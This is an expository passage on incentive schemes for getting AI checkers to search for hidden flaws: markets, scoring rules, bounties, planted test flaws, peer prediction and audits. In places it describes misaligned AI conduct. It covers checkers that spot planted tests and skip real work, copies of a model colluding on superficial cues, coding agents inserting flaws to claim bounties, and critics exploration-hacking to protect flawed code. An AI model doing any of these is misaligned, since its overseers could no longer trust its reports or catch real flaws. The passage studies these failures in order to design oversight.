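In the running example, the market opens at 10%. An investigator finds a flaw 8% of the time, moves the price to 100% and earns b ln 10, or about 2.30b. Otherwise it moves the price to 2.2%. This earns 0.083b if the code is sound and loses 1.53b if the search missed a flaw, for an average gain of 0.048b. Its expected profit before costs is therefore

0.08 × 2.303b + 0.92 × 0.048b ≈ 0.229b

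The 0.229 is the *mutual information* between the search result and the truth, which is the average amount by which the search reduces uncertainty. Uncertainty about the flaw is 0.325 nats before the search and averages 0.096 nats after it (one nat is about 1.44 bits). *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* proves that, in general, a trader who reveals information earns, on average, b times the information this adds to what earlier traders have revealed.

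The agent therefore investigates if 0.229b is greater than c, so b must be at least about 4.37c. At that level, the sponsor expects to pay c, the cost of the search, and can lose at most 4.37c × 2.303, or about 10.1c. At a flaw rate of 1%, a search yields only 0.042 nats, so the sponsor needs a b of about 24c and could lose up to 111c, although it still expects to pay c.

Suppose the search costs $15, like a cheap code review, so b is about $65.60. An agent that finds a flaw can push the price to 99% by buying 445 claims for $295. It later collects $445. An agent that finds nothing sells about 105 claims. It earns $5.47 if the code is sound and loses $100 if it missed a flaw. The agent's owner therefore needs several hundred dollars of working capital to earn an average of $15, and must be able to cover a loss.

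Hanson shows that the sponsor minimises its expected payments by setting the opening price at its own honest estimate. If it opened at 50% when everyone knows that 10% of changes have flaws, the first agent to move the price to 10% would expect to earn 0.37b, or 1.6c, without looking at any code. Opening at 50% would reduce the sponsor's maximum loss to about 3c but raise its expected outlay from c to 2.6c.

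Adding up maximum losses also overstates what a sponsor is likely to pay across many markets. For 1,000 code changes, the maximum losses total about 10,000c. But if flaws occur independently and one agent investigates each change, the sponsor expects to pay 1,000c, with a standard deviation of about 90c, and would rarely pay more than 1,200c. Flaws would not be independent if a library bug affected hundreds of the changes at once, so the sponsor would need a larger reserve to cover that risk.

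Such related flaws are also a reason to let agents bet on combinations, since an agent might know that a bug in one file is probably also in another file that uses the same code. Hanson shows that with a fixed b, accepting bets on every combination of events doesn't raise the sponsor's maximum expected payment above that of separate markets. A bet that one file is flawed if a second one is also leaves the second file's probability of being flawed unchanged. But with many files, updating the prices can take too much computation to be practical.

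### When the sponsor wants more than one search

After one unsuccessful search, a second search reveals only 0.077 nats, so it is worthwhile only if b is at least about 13c. If the sponsor sets b that high from the start, the first investigator earns about 3c for a search that costs c. The sponsor expects to pay 3.9c in total for an average of 1.9 searches.

*Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) argues that the amount a market maker pays out should match what the sponsor thinks the information is worth. That suggests raising b only after the first search, but an agent that foresees the increase and finds a flaw can pretend it found nothing and move the price down to 2.2%, losing 6.7c. When the sponsor opens a second market at that price with a b of 13c, the agent reveals the flaw and earns about 50c, compared with the 10c it would have earned by reporting honestly.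 A sponsor that pays for searches in stages should therefore exclude the first investigator and its owner from the second market.

A market with several agents may also fail to combine what they know. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) studies a market scoring rule in which traders can buy a signal before each trade. If a claim pays a different amount in every possible situation and signals are cheap enough, the price is guaranteed to reach the claim's true value, whatever the traders know at the start. This guarantee can appear suddenly as signals get cheaper, whereas the average of the traders' separately reported opinions improves gradually.

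This guarantee doesn't cover all claims on flaws, because such claims usually pay the same amount in many situations. A claim that pays in only one situation, such as a claim on a crash that requires two conditions to hold together, is safe even without signals. But suppose a program fails if two modules use different units, and each of two agents knows the units in one module. If both think a mismatch is unlikely, neither may find even a cheap signal worth buying, and the price can stay low even though the agents together know the answer. The model assumes that traders could settle the question by pooling their private information, so it doesn't cover flaws that nobody has evidence about yet.

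### If the truth comes out only sometimes

These markets need the ground truth for sound code as well as flawed code. An overseer that can't audit everything could wait until trading closes, pick a tenth of the changes at random to audit, and cancel the trades on the rest. An investigation then pays off a tenth as often, so b has to be ten times larger, about 44c. The expected subsidy is still c per change, but the sponsor could lose up to 101c on a change it audits and must also pay for the audits.

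Treating code as sound unless someone demonstrates a flaw would avoid the audits, but it lets an agent profit without searching if no one else is likely to look. The agent knows that if it doesn't search, nobody will demonstrate a flaw, so it can push the price to zero and earn 0.105b. Searching raises its expected profit to 0.281b, an increase of only 0.176b. To motivate a search that costs c, the sponsor therefore needs a b of about 5.7c and expects to pay 1.6c.

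### Scoring rules designed to reward effort

A sponsor can also use other scoring rules to pay for improvement over an opening forecast. As in the forecasting contest, a search improves the quadratic score by 0.070 at a flaw rate of 10% and by 0.0079 at 1%, so the reward scale K has to be about 14c at the 10% rate and 127c at the 1% rate. The sponsor could lose at most 11.5c and 124c respectively, somewhat more than with the logarithmic rule.

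Subtracting the opening forecast's score makes a much bigger difference. If the sponsor didn't subtract it, it would pay about 13.9c for every change at a flaw rate of 10%, nearly all of it for knowledge that everyone already had, and about 126c at a flaw rate of 1%.

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020), by Li, Hartline, Shan and Wu, identifies the rule that best motivates a single fixed effort when scores must stay within a limited range. This rule is *V-shaped*. The agent in effect bets on whether the truth is above or below the prior, and its payment doesn't depend on how far its belief has moved. For hidden flaws, this is equivalent to paying a bounty of c/(πd) for each confirmed flaw and charging a fine for each false alarm. In the running example, the bounty is 12.5c and the fine is 1.4c.

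The paper proves that the quadratic rule can be arbitrarily worse than the V-shaped rule. For hidden flaws, the difference is small because a successful search is decisive. The quadratic rule needs a range of 14.2c at a flaw rate of 10%, compared with 12.5c for the V-shaped rule, and 127c at 1%, compared with 125c. But if an investigation yields only a weak clue, which moves the probability from 10% to either 8% or 12%, the quadratic rule needs a range of 2,500c and the V-shaped rule needs only 90c. An overseer therefore has much more to gain from switching to the V-shaped rule when it wants agents to gather weak evidence than when it wants them to search for hidden flaws.

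*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) considers an agent that has to predict a coin of unknown bias and can first flip it as often as it likes, at a fixed cost per flip. After n flips, another flip improves the expected score by an amount proportional to 1/n², so the agent stops at an n proportional to √(reward/cost per flip). Its average error is proportional to 1/√n, so the error falls with the fourth root of the reward, and halving it takes sixteen times as much reward.

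Each rule has an *incentivization index*, which is proportional to the average error when flips are cheap and the rules pay a perfectly informed agent equally on average. The index is 0.253 for the best possible rule, 0.260 for the logarithmic rule and 0.279 for the quadratic rule. Because error falls only with the fourth root of the reward, the logarithmic rule needs about 12% more reward than the best rule to achieve the same error, and the quadratic rule about 48% more. The coin is a poor model of a search for one hidden flaw. It better describes an agent that estimates a system's flaw rate by testing many outputs, where each test is like a flip.

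The table compares the smallest subsidies that make one search for a hidden flaw worthwhile. The sponsor expects to pay c in every case.

| Scheme | Setting at a 10% flaw rate | Most the sponsor can lose | Setting at a 1% flaw rate | Most the sponsor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic market | b = 4.4c | 10.1c | b = 24c | 111c |
| Quadratic market | K = 14c | 11.5c | K = 127c | 124c |
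| Bounty | 12.5c | 12.5c | 125c | 125c |

The logarithmic market has the lowest maximum loss partly because it puts more risk on the investigator. At a flaw rate of 10%, an honest agent that misses a flaw loses 6.7c in the logarithmic market, 2.1c in the quadratic market and nothing under the bounty. No design is best in every respect. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) shows that, for a given maximum loss, no market maker can offer more liquidity than another at every price. A sponsor looking for rare flaws needs liquidity at low prices and needs less near 50%.

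### Bounties for confirmed flaws

A bounty is simpler to run than a market, and it needs no audit of clean code because the finder demonstrates the flaw. But it pays nothing for an unsuccessful search, so the overseer learns less about code in which nobody reports a flaw.

As in the inspection game, the fine for a false alarm has to cancel the gain from reporting blindly, so it must be π/(1 − π) times the bounty, where π is the flaw rate. The agent then does best to report whenever it thinks the probability of a flaw is above π. If the fine equalled the bounty, the agent would keep quiet about any suspicion it thought less than 50% likely to be right. The fine is less important if the agent has to point to the flaw, since blind guesses will then rarely succeed, but the overseer may still want compensation for the time it spends on bad reports.

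Bounties that depend on severity can also encourage agents to exaggerate. Suppose a minor flaw pays 5c and a severe one pays 50c. A search costs c and finds a minor flaw 20% of the time if the agent looks for minor flaws, or a severe flaw 4% of the time if it looks for severe ones. An agent that reports honestly expects a reward of 1c from the first search and 2c from the second, so it looks for severe flaws. But suppose the overseer accepts a minor flaw as severe one time in five and otherwise pays the minor bounty. Exaggeration then raises the expected reward from the first search to 2.8c, so the agent looks for minor flaws and reports them all as severe. A fine of more than 11.25c for each rejected exaggeration would make exaggerating a minor flaw less profitable than reporting it honestly. The overseer could also base the bounty on the harm that the agent can demonstrate, which would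 leave less to dispute about severity.

The most serious danger is paying an agent that can create the flaws it finds. A coding agent that inserts a flaw already knows where it is, so the full 12.5c is profit for the agent or an accomplice. This profit grows as real flaws become rarer, reaching 125c at a flaw rate of 1%. The logarithmic market has the same problem, since an agent that secretly adds a flaw can earn 10.1c by betting on it. Chen and colleagues say that markets should not list contracts that give traders an incentive to cause the event they are betting on.

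An overseer can bar agents with write access from collecting bounties, and open bounties only on code that is already frozen. It can also charge the author's owner more than the bounty for each confirmed flaw, much as some rollups destroy part of a forfeited deposit. The charge works only if the overseer can trace who wrote the code. Copies of one model need particular care, because one could leave a flaw for another to find.

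### Paying for reports or for new evidence

Many flaws take several pieces of evidence to establish, and an overseer may want to pay for each piece. But the overseer could end up paying for repeats, as in a simulation by Chen and colleagues where a monitor paid per report flooded the record with them. Their November 2026 paper studies what they call a HyperMarket, a market in which learning agents perform core functions such as supplying liquidity or settling claims. Each simulated world had 60 possible contracts on dataset releases, traded over 12 days. Independent sources of evidence appeared at random, an average of three per contract, and each source led to an average of two repeats that added nothing new.

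A sponsor had a budget of 400 units to divide among a monitor that looked for sources, a logarithmic market maker and a reviewer who settled the contracts. Ten traders used strong agents, ten used weak agents, and ten traded slowly on private information alone. Under payment per report, the average number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per world across 40 worlds that the researchers had not used for tuning. The number rose in 34 of those worlds.

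Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows "largely by construction". In their model, paying per report makes repeats profitable, and processing the repeats leaves the reviewer less effort for settling contracts correctly. The simulation illustrates how the problem could arise, but its numbers depend on the chosen settings. The market's overall score, which rewards accurate final prices and subtracts half a point for each wrongly settled contract, rose only from 2.62 to 2.71 when the sponsor paid for new evidence.

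The simulation also suggests that a sponsor should judge the parts of a subsidy together. When researchers added improvements to a basic design in different orders, ideal liquidity raised the overall score by 0.37 if it came first but by nothing if it came last. Better information raised the score by 0.09 if it came first and 0.33 if it came last. When the market maker aimed only to minimise its own losses, it chose the smallest b available, which leaves informed traders little to earn.

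In six further worlds, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 read news items about 180 contracts and gave a probability for each day. The researchers then replayed these probabilities under different market designs. Being represented by Sonnet was an advantage in all six worlds when the monitor's pay depended on new evidence. When the monitor was paid per report, the average gap was 2.9 with a margin of 3.9, so it could not be distinguished from zero.

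These six worlds show that the way a sponsor pays for evidence can affect who profits from a stronger model, but they don't explain why. Chen and colleagues had assumed that weaker agents would count repeats as new evidence, but repeats hardly changed either model's accuracy. The news came from templates, and the researchers call the experiment a pilot because it has only six worlds. Neither model played the monitor or decided whether to pay for evidence, so the experiment can't show that a language model would flood a market with repeats, or that a larger subsidy would make it investigate.

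## What can be done when nobody learns the truth?

Bounties and scoring subsidies pay out only when someone establishes whether a flaw was there, and for many hidden flaws nobody ever does. A back door may sit unused for years, and a subtly wrong answer to a research question may look right to everyone who reads it. An overseer can still pay for searching in these cases by planting flaws it knows about, comparing the checkers' reports with one another, or funding an occasional thorough audit.

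### Testing the monitor

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, asks how to pay a monitor when monitoring takes effort and only the monitor sees the result. In the example that opens Rahman's 2010 working version, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night, which she has no time to do herself. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob will report one without looking. A flat wage gives him no reason to look either.

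Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which report he'll be paid for unless he counts the money.

In the general version, a principal secretly tells a worker to shirk with probability m, and monitoring costs c. The monitor gets c/m for correctly reporting that the worker shirked and c/(1 − m) for correctly reporting that it worked. A monitor who guesses earns c on average either way. One who looks earns 2c but spends c, so it does as well as a guesser, and a slightly higher payment makes looking strictly better. As these secret tests become rarer, the payment for catching one grows without limit. If the principal tests the monitor once in a hundred times, it must pay 100c for each test caught.

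Half of the 2c only offsets what a guesser could earn. Someone overseeing code can avoid most of this expense by requiring the checker to point to the flaw, as with a bounty.

Similar tests are common. Rahman mentions airport security, where officials superimpose images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where requesters slip in images whose quality they already know.

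Ann's scheme can punish Bob for telling the truth if other people also steal. Suppose a waiter takes money on 1% of nights and Ann on 5%. Bob should report any mismatch he finds, because Ann is responsible five times out of six, but he loses his wage when he reports one caused by the waiter. If Bob learned to recognise Ann's thefts, he would report those and keep quiet about the waiter's.

### How many flaws to plant

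In the inspection game, a checker that earned 20c per catch and had a detection rate of 80% would investigate only if at least 6.25% of outputs had a flaw. Suppose the true flaw rate is 1%. If the overseer plants flaws in a share m of outputs and pays for every flaw found, investigating pays when

(0.01 + m) × 0.8 × 20c ≥ c

so m must be at least 5.25%. Out of 1,000 code changes, about 52 would have a planted flaw and 10 a real one. The checker would find about 50 of these in total and earn about 1,000c, which is what its searches cost.

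This assumes that the overseer can confirm a real flaw once the checker points to it. If it can't, it can reward the checker only for finding planted flaws, and it has to plant them in 6.25% of outputs. The checker will still report the real flaws it finds, as long as it can't tell them from planted ones and loses little by making a report that matches no planted flaw.

An overseer that can confirm real flaws could instead raise the reward to 125c and plant no flaws. But then only one search in 125 would succeed, compared with one in 20 when flaws are planted, so an agent in training would see evidence that searching is worthwhile much less often.

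Planted flaws also deter a producer that would otherwise add deliberate shortcuts up to the 6.25% threshold. If the overseer's flaws already bring the total to that threshold, any shortcut the producer adds will exceed it.

Planting flaws also lets the overseer estimate the detection rate, which is otherwise hard to measure. If a checker finds 42 of 52 planted flaws, its detection rate is about 80%. If it also finds 8 real flaws, there were probably about 10 real flaws in total. Both estimates depend on the planted flaws being as hard to find as the real ones.

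### Forced errors in Truebit

A planted flaw must not reach users. When the overseer inserts the flaw itself, it can keep the original and release that. It is harder when nobody trusts anybody to do the planting, which is the situation that Teutsch and Reitwießner faced in designing Truebit, a system that outsources long computations for a blockchain. Their remedy for the verifier's dilemma is to make the party that does the computation, called the solver, occasionally submit a wrong answer. It works as follows:

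1. The solver prepares a correct answer and an incorrect one, and publishes a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint that commits the solver to an answer without revealing it.
2. A random draw determines whether the solver must present the incorrect answer. The draw combines a secret number that the solver fixed in advance with data from the next block of the blockchain, so the solver can't predict the result when it commits to its answers.
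3. Verifiers decide whether to challenge the answer. They don't yet know the solver's secret number, so they can't tell whether the solver was forced to make an error.
4. If a verifier challenges a forced error, it wins a jackpot. The solver then reveals the correct answer, and the customer receives that one.

Teutsch and Reitwießner set the rate of forced errors at one in a thousand tasks. The jackpot must therefore be at least 1,000 times the cost of a check, or 1,250 times if a check finds only 80% of errors. Customers fund the jackpot through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation. If k verifiers challenge the same error, each receives the jackpot divided by 2ᵏ⁻¹. A verifier therefore gains nothing by entering under two names, and loses a quarter of the prize by using three.

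They call the attraction of forced errors the system's "Achilles' heel", because such a large prize also tempts people to look for ways to win it without checking. An overseer of AI agents can reduce this risk by planting flaws after the producer has finished, so that the producer has nothing to leak. It could also use hashes, as the system does. An overseer that pays outside firms for catching flaws would save money by denying that it had planted one, so it could reassure the firms by publishing a hash of its list of planted flaws beforehand.

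### What happens if the checker recognises the tests?

The checker can skip most changes without being certain which ones are tests. Suppose a quick glance lets it pick out a tenth of all changes that contains 80% of the planted flaws, perhaps because the inserted code has an unusual style, while real flaws are spread evenly across all changes. If 5.25% of changes have a planted flaw and 1% have a real one, about 43% of changes in the suspicious tenth have a flaw, compared with about 2.2% of the others. Since 2.2% is well below 6.25%, the checker searches only the suspicious tenth.

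The checker then finds 64% of the planted flaws but only 8% of the real ones. An overseer that relied on the planted flaws would overestimate the checker's success rate on real flaws by a factor of eight. A model that can often tell a test from real work could therefore pass most of its tests while leaving nearly all the real work unchecked.

Planted flaws can also be easier to find than real ones. Suppose a scan costing 0.2c finds 80% of the planted flaws and no real ones. The scan nets 0.84c − 0.2c = 0.64c on average, while a full search breaks even. The checker would choose the scan, and the overseer would see the 80% detection rate it wanted.

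An overseer can make planted flaws harder to recognize as planted by reusing genuine mistakes that people found in earlier work, as long as the checker hasn't seen them in training. It can also train one model to plant flaws and another to identify which flaws were planted, rewarding the first when the second fails. The overseer can't confirm that either method has worked just from the number of planted flaws the checker finds.

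Collusion is another problem. In Rahman's model, the worker could tell the monitor what the principal had asked for, and both could stop working. Rahman replies that keeping the secret is still an equilibrium, but that offers little reassurance if the worker and monitor are copies of one model. Adding more AI monitors to watch the first one may not help either. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers guardians who each watch the next and can strike deals with their neighbors to avoid punishment. If rewards and punishments are limited and the guardians have no ethical motives, nobody guards anything.

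*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) drops forced errors and jackpots. Instead, it has several solvers do the same task, requires each to submit an answer, and compares the answers.

### Paying checkers to agree

*Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, extends this idea to reports that nobody can verify. It pays agents according to how their reports relate to other agents' reports. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes the method as using a proper scoring rule to reward reports that help to predict what others report.

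In the running example, where 10% of changes have a flaw, suppose two checkers search the same change and their misses are independent. If the first finds a flaw, the second has an 80% chance of finding it too, and if the first finds nothing, the second has a 1.7% chance of finding a flaw. The overseer turns the first checker's report into one of these two forecasts and scores that forecast against the second checker's report.

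With the quadratic rule, a checker that investigates and reports honestly has an expected score of 0.971, compared with 0.922 for one that reports "no flaw" without investigating. Investigating therefore raises the expected score by 0.049, less than the 0.070 in the contest scored against the truth. To set up this scoring, the overseer must know both the flaw rate and how well the checkers search.

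A more serious problem arises if both checkers always report "no flaw" without looking. Each forecast of 1.7% is then nearly perfect, and both checkers score 0.9997. They earn more than honest checkers and avoid the work of searching.

Dasgupta and Ghosh designed a mechanism to remove this temptation when crowds of people label images or grade one another's coursework, with each person judging several items. A person gets 1 point for agreeing with a partner about an item they both judged, minus the agreement expected from how often each of them gives each answer on other items. In the simplest version, the mechanism compares the person's report on a second item with the partner's report on a third, and subtracts 1 point if they match.

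If both agents always report "no flaw", they agree on the shared item but also on the other two, so they get 1 − 1 = 0. Honest checkers do better:

- On a shared change, both find a flaw 6.4% of the time and neither does 90.4% of the time, so they agree with probability 96.8%.
- On two unrelated changes, each reports a flaw 8% of the time, so they agree with probability 0.08² + 0.92² ≈ 85.3%.

Each checker that investigates expects to earn the difference, 0.115. A checker that doesn't investigate earns zero on average, whether it always gives the same answer or flips a coin. With a reward scale of K, investigating is worthwhile if 0.115K is greater than c, so K must be at least about 8.7c. At that scale, the overseer pays each checker about c on average, and together the checkers find 96% of the flaws.

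For flaw rate π and detection rate d, the expected reward is 2πd²(1 − π). At a flaw rate of 1%, this is only 0.013, so K must be about 79c. Dasgupta and Ghosh also note that their payments shrink towards zero when nearly all items are alike. Like the others, this mechanism therefore needs larger rewards when flaws are rare.

They prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays the agents more. The proof assumes that agents don't know who their partners are, and that an agent that makes no effort learns nothing.

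### Agreeing on the wrong thing

That last assumption is doubtful for code, which has many features that take no effort to read. Suppose two checkers both report a flaw whenever a change has an even number of lines. They always agree about a shared change, and agree half the time about unrelated ones. Each earns 0.5, more than four times the honest reward, without looking for flaws. Neither can gain by investigating alone, because its findings would not correlate with its partner's reports.

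People would have to arrange such a pact, but copies of one model might end up with something like it without communicating, because a superficial feature that makes one copy suspicious will probably make the other suspicious too.

Shared mistakes have a similar effect. If two copies miss exactly the same 20% of flaws, each receives a reward of 0.147, compared with 0.115 if their misses are independent, even though together they find fewer flaws. If they also mistake the same harmless pattern for a flaw in 5% of clean changes, the reward rises to 0.219, nearly twice that of accurate checkers whose misses are independent.

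An agent may also have a reason to hide unusually subtle flaws, which are the ones an overseer most needs to hear about. Under the simplest version of the mechanism, an agent gains from reporting a flaw only if its partner is more likely than usual to report one too. In the running example, a checker does better to keep quiet about a flaw that it thinks its partner has less than an 8% chance of finding.

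### Peer prediction with language models

A richer report can ease that last problem. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to written answers, including the reasoning behind them. Several models, the participants, answer a question. A separate and usually much smaller model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's reward is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. A participant that solves a tricky problem can often also help the expert predict where others will go wrong, so it may be able to disclose a subtle flaw without losing reward.

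In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second step restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters and nobody used the correct answers in training. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

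Peer prediction was better at detecting deception when the expert was much weaker than the participants. It still worked when the size difference was a hundredfold, while ordinary model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because a weak expert can't answer the question itself, so it relies heavily on the other participants' answers, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

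Peer prediction may still not be the best choice when a capable judge is available. In one test, its scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correct answers when it used its best expert, a model with half a billion parameters. The correlation was −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, but 0.24 when a model of that size was used as an ordinary judge. Results also varied by subject. Across topics in mathematics, average scores had a correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy, but the correlation was close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

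Agreement among deceivers was a problem here too. In one test, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of the same model and a 7-billion-parameter expert. When one copy was deceptive, it scored worse than the others. When two or three were deceptive, they scored better than the honest copies. With a much smaller expert, honest copies still scored better when there were two deceivers, but results were mixed when there were three.

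Their theorems, like those of Dasgupta and Ghosh, don't cover collusion. They also assume that participants get their knowledge without effort, and the experiments don't penalize participants for reasoning. So although the reward favors informative answers, neither the theory nor the experiments establish that a model would put effort into a search to produce one.

### Markets that settle themselves

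Peer prediction can also take the form of a market, as in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023). Agents forecast in turn, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed probability of ending. When it ends, it treats the final forecast as the truth and pays most agents according to how much closer they moved the market to it. The last few agents receive a flat fee instead, because they could have influenced the final forecast too much.

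The final agent is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because it knows what everyone before it reported and has evidence of its own. If enough independent evidence arrives after an agent's turn, that agent has little influence on the final forecast, so it does best by reporting its real belief. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves the forecast and everyone earns zero, so lazy agreement earns no reward.

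The proof assumes a common prior and evidence that is independent given the truth. It also rules out evidence that settles the question alone, so it doesn't strictly cover the decisive search in the running example, but the example still shows what can go wrong when evidence takes resources to gather. Suppose the market opens at 10%, and an idle agent pretends to have searched and reports 2.2%. If later agents discover the truth, the idle agent loses 0.078b on average, where b is the liquidity parameter from Hanson's market. If they believe the report and don't search, the market ends at 2.2% and the idle agent gains 0.048b.

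Honesty therefore depends on later agents searching, but as in Hanson's market, each unsuccessful search makes the next one less worthwhile. For a third search to be worthwhile, b must be about 47c, even ignoring the chance of getting only the flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues leave costly effort to future work.

The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes their design as more a form of peer prediction than a true market. It expresses scepticism about self-resolving markets in general, because a claim that pays out according to its own final price has no fundamental value, much like an asset in a bubble. It mentions a market on scientific replications that was 75% accurate and that the organisers eventually settled on its final prices. But the traders had expected it to settle on the replication results, so its accuracy is weak evidence about markets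 whose traders know they will never be settled on the true outcome.

Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, combine a self-resolving market with a public chat. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money. When trading stops, a random draw settles the claims, with the chance of "yes" equal to the final price. The organisers ask participants to trade as if the truth will settle the claims, and to post their evidence after they trade.

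Suppose an agent can prove that a code change has a flaw while the price is still 10 cents. It can spend its whole stake on claims at that price and then post the proof. If everyone else trades on the evidence, the price rises to $1, the draw is certain to come out "yes", and the agent has ten times its original stake. The organisers can convert play money into real rewards, so nobody has to risk their own money to take part.

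Osipov and Osipov assume that experts already have their evidence and that others can check it. If a single agent can demonstrate a flaw, a bounty is simpler. The market is more useful when several agents hold evidence that proves a flaw only when combined. The market offers little for an unsuccessful search, which is hard to prove in a chat. And if one party controlled most of the traders, as a company running many copies of a model might, it could set the price. Osipov and Osipov reply that the evidence in the chat would at least let an observer see that the final price was unjustified.

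### How often to audit

The overseer can also pay to learn the truth about some outputs. Suppose checkers report on every output, and the overseer then picks a share a of outputs at random and audits them thoroughly. A checker's pay depends on its report only if the output is audited, in which case a correct report earns M more than a wrong one.

The best report for an idle checker is "no flaw", which is wrong whenever there is a flaw. Searching reduces the chance of being wrong by πd. It is therefore worthwhile if

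a ≥ c/(πdM)

With a detection rate of 80%, the smallest audit rates are:

| Reward at stake, M | Flaw rate 10% | Flaw rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20c | 62.5% | Not possible |
| 125c | 10% | 100% |
| 1,250c | 1% | 10% |
| 12,500c | 0.1% | 1% |

If an audit costs 100c and the flaw rate is 1%, auditing 10% of outputs adds 10c to the cost of each, ten times the cost of the check. Raising M from 1,250c to 12,500c lets the overseer audit only 1% of outputs, which adds c to the cost of each. An overseer that pays real money can put M at stake as a fine instead of paying it out every time. In this example, it could pay 1.25c for each report and fine the checker M whenever an audit proves the report wrong. An honest checker would lose an average of 0.25c per report in fines and just cover its costs, but its owner would need to be able to pay a fine of 12,500c.

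A large M is easy to set in training, but with 1% audits and a flaw rate of 1%, an idle checker is caught only once in 10,000 outputs and a diligent one once in 50,000. Telling the two apart would take a great many outputs.

Researchers disagree about whether audits are practical. Dasgupta and Ghosh dismiss random checking and planted test items as very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate effort. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, compared peer prediction backed by some access to the truth with a simpler scheme that sometimes pays for agreeing with the truth and otherwise pays unconditionally. They found that the simpler scheme gives stronger guarantees while requiring less frequent checks against the truth than many peer-prediction mechanisms do. The stakes may explain part of the disagreement. A crowd worker who earns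 a few cents per item can't lose much in an audit, so audits would have to be frequent.

The pact about even line numbers suggests why adding peer prediction to audits can backfire. Suppose that in Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism, a checker's partner is sometimes a perfect auditor and otherwise another member of the pact. At a flaw rate of 10%, a checker who searches earns 0.144 when paired with the auditor and nothing when paired with a member. A checker who follows the pact earns nothing with the auditor and 0.5 with a member. Even if searching took no effort, a checker would leave the pact only if its partner was the auditor at least 78% of the time. Larger rewards wouldn't lower this figure, because they also raise the value of the pact. With audits alone, following the pact earns nothing, and the overseer can audit less often by raising M.

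A checker also can't tell from an output that it will be audited, as it might with a planted flaw, because the overseer chooses which outputs to audit after the checker has reported. Even a limited number of audits can therefore help show whether a checker recognises planted flaws. At a flaw rate of 1%, auditing 1,000 outputs would find about 10 real flaws. A diligent checker would already have reported about eight of them, and the checker that searched only the suspicious-looking tenth of outputs would have reported about one.

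## Do language models investigate when the payoffs say they should?

The calculations so far assume that an agent investigates whenever it expects to gain more than c. A language model may not work out what it would gain, or may work it out and not act on it. Training can produce the right behavior without this calculation, by strengthening whatever habits earned the most reward. But it can only strengthen habits the model already shows sometimes.

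### How training turns rewards into habits

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely in future. Suppose a critic makes eight attempts at each code change in the running example and investigates in 1% of them. Only about one in 160 groups of eight attempts would include a successful investigation at a flaw rate of 10%, and about one in 1,600 at a flaw rate of 1%. If the critic already investigated half the time, about one group in ten would include a success at the higher flaw rate, so training would reinforce searching much sooner. A developer can therefore speed up learning by first training the critic to imitate thorough reviews, or by starting with work that has many flaws.

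The way training compares attempts can also distort the incentive. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of the critic's attempts object without investigating and get −1, while an eighth investigates, which lowers its reward by 0.05. If the eighth finds a flaw, it gets 0.95, which is 1.95 more than the others, and its adjusted score is about 2.65. If it finds nothing, it gets −1.05, which is only 0.05 less than the others, but its adjusted score is about −2.65. Because the large gain and the small loss count equally and investigating finds nothing 92% of the time, training discourages it, even though it raises the reward by 0.11 on average.

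A penalty of 0.01 for investigating would have the same effect. With no penalty, an unsuccessful search would score the same as the other attempts, and only the successes would affect training. Even a small penalty on the length of a critic's reasoning could therefore teach it to stop searching. Random variation in the judge's verdicts would weaken this effect by raising the standard deviation. A developer can avoid the effect by dividing by a fixed number instead of the standard deviation.

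If a developer describes a reward in a model's instructions but does not train the model on it, the model may follow the stated payoffs or habits from earlier training, such as testing code before commenting on it.

### What the debate safety case asks of training

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that depends on training to bring the debaters close to an equilibrium. A developer would have to show that models can carry out equilibrium strategies with realistic amounts of computation, that training has converged, and that the resulting strategies aren't much worse than the best available.

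A critic may stop improving in training without having learned that searching for flaws would earn more reward. If it writes plausible objections without looking, and finding a flaw takes ten steps, then opening one more file earns nothing, so no small change may help. A model might also deliberately avoid a strategy so that training can't reinforce it, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. For example, a critic trying to protect flawed code could avoid running the tests that would expose the flaws.

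UK AISI wants developers to obtain *exploration guarantees*, evidence that a model isn't passing up much reward, but says it doesn't yet know how to get robust ones. One of its ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training the opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't passing up much reward. A developer could test investigation in a similar way by freezing the defender and forcing the critic to search every change. In the running example with c = 0.05, a rise of about 0.11 in the critic's reward per debate would show that training had missed a better strategy.

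### Models that pay to look

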